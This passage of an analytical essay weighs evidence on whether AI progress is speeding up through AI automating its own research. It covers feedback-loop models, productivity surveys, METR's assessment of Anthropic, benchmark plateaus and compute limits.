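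Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They also found possible ways round two obstacles, the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the computing power that experiments need. Davidson's later simulations with Thomas Houlden use ratios from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If extra copies of AI researchers add less than proportionally to research effort, so that effort grows as computing power raised to the power 0.8, a ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.96. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, 1.07, is also close to the threshold, so fairly small errors in these estimates could reverse the answer.

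Cunningham and colleagues ask a slightly different question. They want to know whether AI progress could keep speeding up while the number of researchers, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Full automation isn't enough for this, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI improves. In their model, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

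return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first number by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so the return is about 1. The third number is about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The condition is then met if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

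They estimate how far current systems are from this threshold by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain over the same range. Technical workers reported smaller increases to METR, of 1.4 to 2 times, which amount to only 2–4% per point.

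Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. Their first number, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, is a weak point. It comes from a 2024 study of the main training run, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold for all parts of training. If research effort still only triples, a tenfold gain raises the return to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7% per point, which 9% would pass. But the fourfold productivity gain is probably a large overestimate, and research effort has recently grown faster. In a note published by METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

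Feedback can also cause a short spurt, which may end because the code has little room left to improve. A *kernel*, the low-level code that runs a calculation on a chip, can at most double in efficiency if it is already at 50%. A spurt can also end when AI improves only some of the algorithms in a system, because the others become bottlenecks. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system sped up one important kernel by 23% but reduced the training time of Google's Gemini models by only 1%.

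Waiting between rounds of improvement would weaken even self-sustaining acceleration. Ord points out that the frequency of compounding matters much more for faster-than-exponential growth than for exponential growth. Under the law dA/dt = A², a level that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one year. If the gains compound only once a quarter, because each new system takes three months to build, the level after a year is 3.65. Under ordinary exponential growth, compounding quarterly instead of continuously lowers the level after a year by only about 10%.

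The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks such losses will dominate. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he accepts that AI now contributes to its own development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. AI agents are good at improving a single number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Many similar agents also repeat one another's ideas. A researcher might get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 every day. People will also still decide who gets scarce computing power.

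These are good reasons to expect diminishing returns from more agents, but weaker reasons to expect a limit on what agents can do, because Lambert's frictions depend partly on how work is divided now. A better agent could assign the 300 tasks itself, although Lambert expects AI to run into the same problem. His prediction of linear progress is hard to test without a scale. The ECI was already rising linearly before AI wrote much of its own code, so another year of linear growth could support either view.

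### Is progress accelerating?

AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by less, about 40%, in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason before answering. Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without such reasoning has risen by only 6.

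The pace has changed little since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. A single score is often uncertain by several points, so a difference between 14 and 16 points a year means little. A new training method is enough to explain a single increase in speed followed by steady improvement, whereas self-sustaining acceleration should make the rate keep rising.

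The companies' figures for their own use of AI have risen much faster:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models.
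- In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings.

Yet in September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The figures can all be right, because they mostly measure how much of the work AI does rather than how fast research advances. Suppose human work takes up a third of the time in a research project and experiments take up the rest. If AI makes the human work four times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.33 times as fast.

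The finding also rests on limited evidence. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was small, and its questions were too coarse and badly framed. METR also thought the argument overlooked a substantial acceleration before full automation.

A newer assessment leaves more room for one. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months and called the risk of even faster acceleration significant. METR's benchmark trend is steeper than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. But the assessment is subjective and covers only one company, and Anthropic withheld most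 of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

AI progress almost certainly sped up in 2024, and the released models show no clear second acceleration up to September 2026. One may have started inside Anthropic since, but outsiders can't yet check. Even a confirmed acceleration would need a further test to determine how much of it came from feedback rather than from more chips and researchers.

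### Is it levelling off?

Individual benchmarks keep levelling off, usually because models have reached the top. The following three were hard when they appeared.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 44% (2020) | About 90% (2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 39% (2023) | About 92% (2025) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 0% (2020) | 76–88% (2024) |

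Scores on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark are the best example of a plateau that came from the limits of one method rather than a permanent limit on progress. Language models scored 0% in 2020 and only about 5% in mid-2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the new reasoning models, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power.

Open problems avoid this difficulty because they have no top mark. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 tables of numbers with 49 multiplications. For tables of complex numbers, nobody found a general method that needed fewer until AlphaEvolve found one with 48 in 2025. The improvement was small, but it was the first in 56 years. AlphaEvolve worked on problems where a program could check every attempt, so its success is weak evidence about research without such checks.

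AI models still score badly on some tests. On GDP.xlsx, a test of professional spreadsheet work from Surge AI, the best model scores 38.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 22.9%. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits from showing them what their models cannot do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI also struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Both results come from a single point in time, and showing a plateau would require similar scores from several generations of models.

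Company productivity looks flat. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Slow adoption explains the lack of effect so far at least as well as a limit on AI does. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI will probably improve first at tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, so research ability could keep growing while many other uses lag.

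The ECI, the broadest measure, shows no sign of levelling off, but its steady rise could be the middle of an S-curve, which is nearly straight. On a logistic curve, growth stays within 10% of its maximum rate between about 34% and 66% of the way up. If the ECI has been on that stretch since September 2024, its rise of about 30 points, from 137 to 167, means that the whole curve must be at least 95 points high and its top must be at 200 or above. That would leave room for more than two years' growth at the present pace.

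The index could also rise more slowly because its inputs run short. At the rates above, growth in training compute adds about 10 points a year and better algorithms about 7, which together slightly exceed the observed pace. Training compute can't grow more than fourfold a year forever, because power and money will eventually limit it. Local opposition already stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would still rise by 7 points a year.

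That depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without more compute. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past progress in algorithms pays off mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, capability rises with A until A reaches 100 and then stops at 10,000. Doubling T would raise that cap fourfold. In that model, a permanent halt in the growth of computing power would cap AI, while a temporary one would only delay it.
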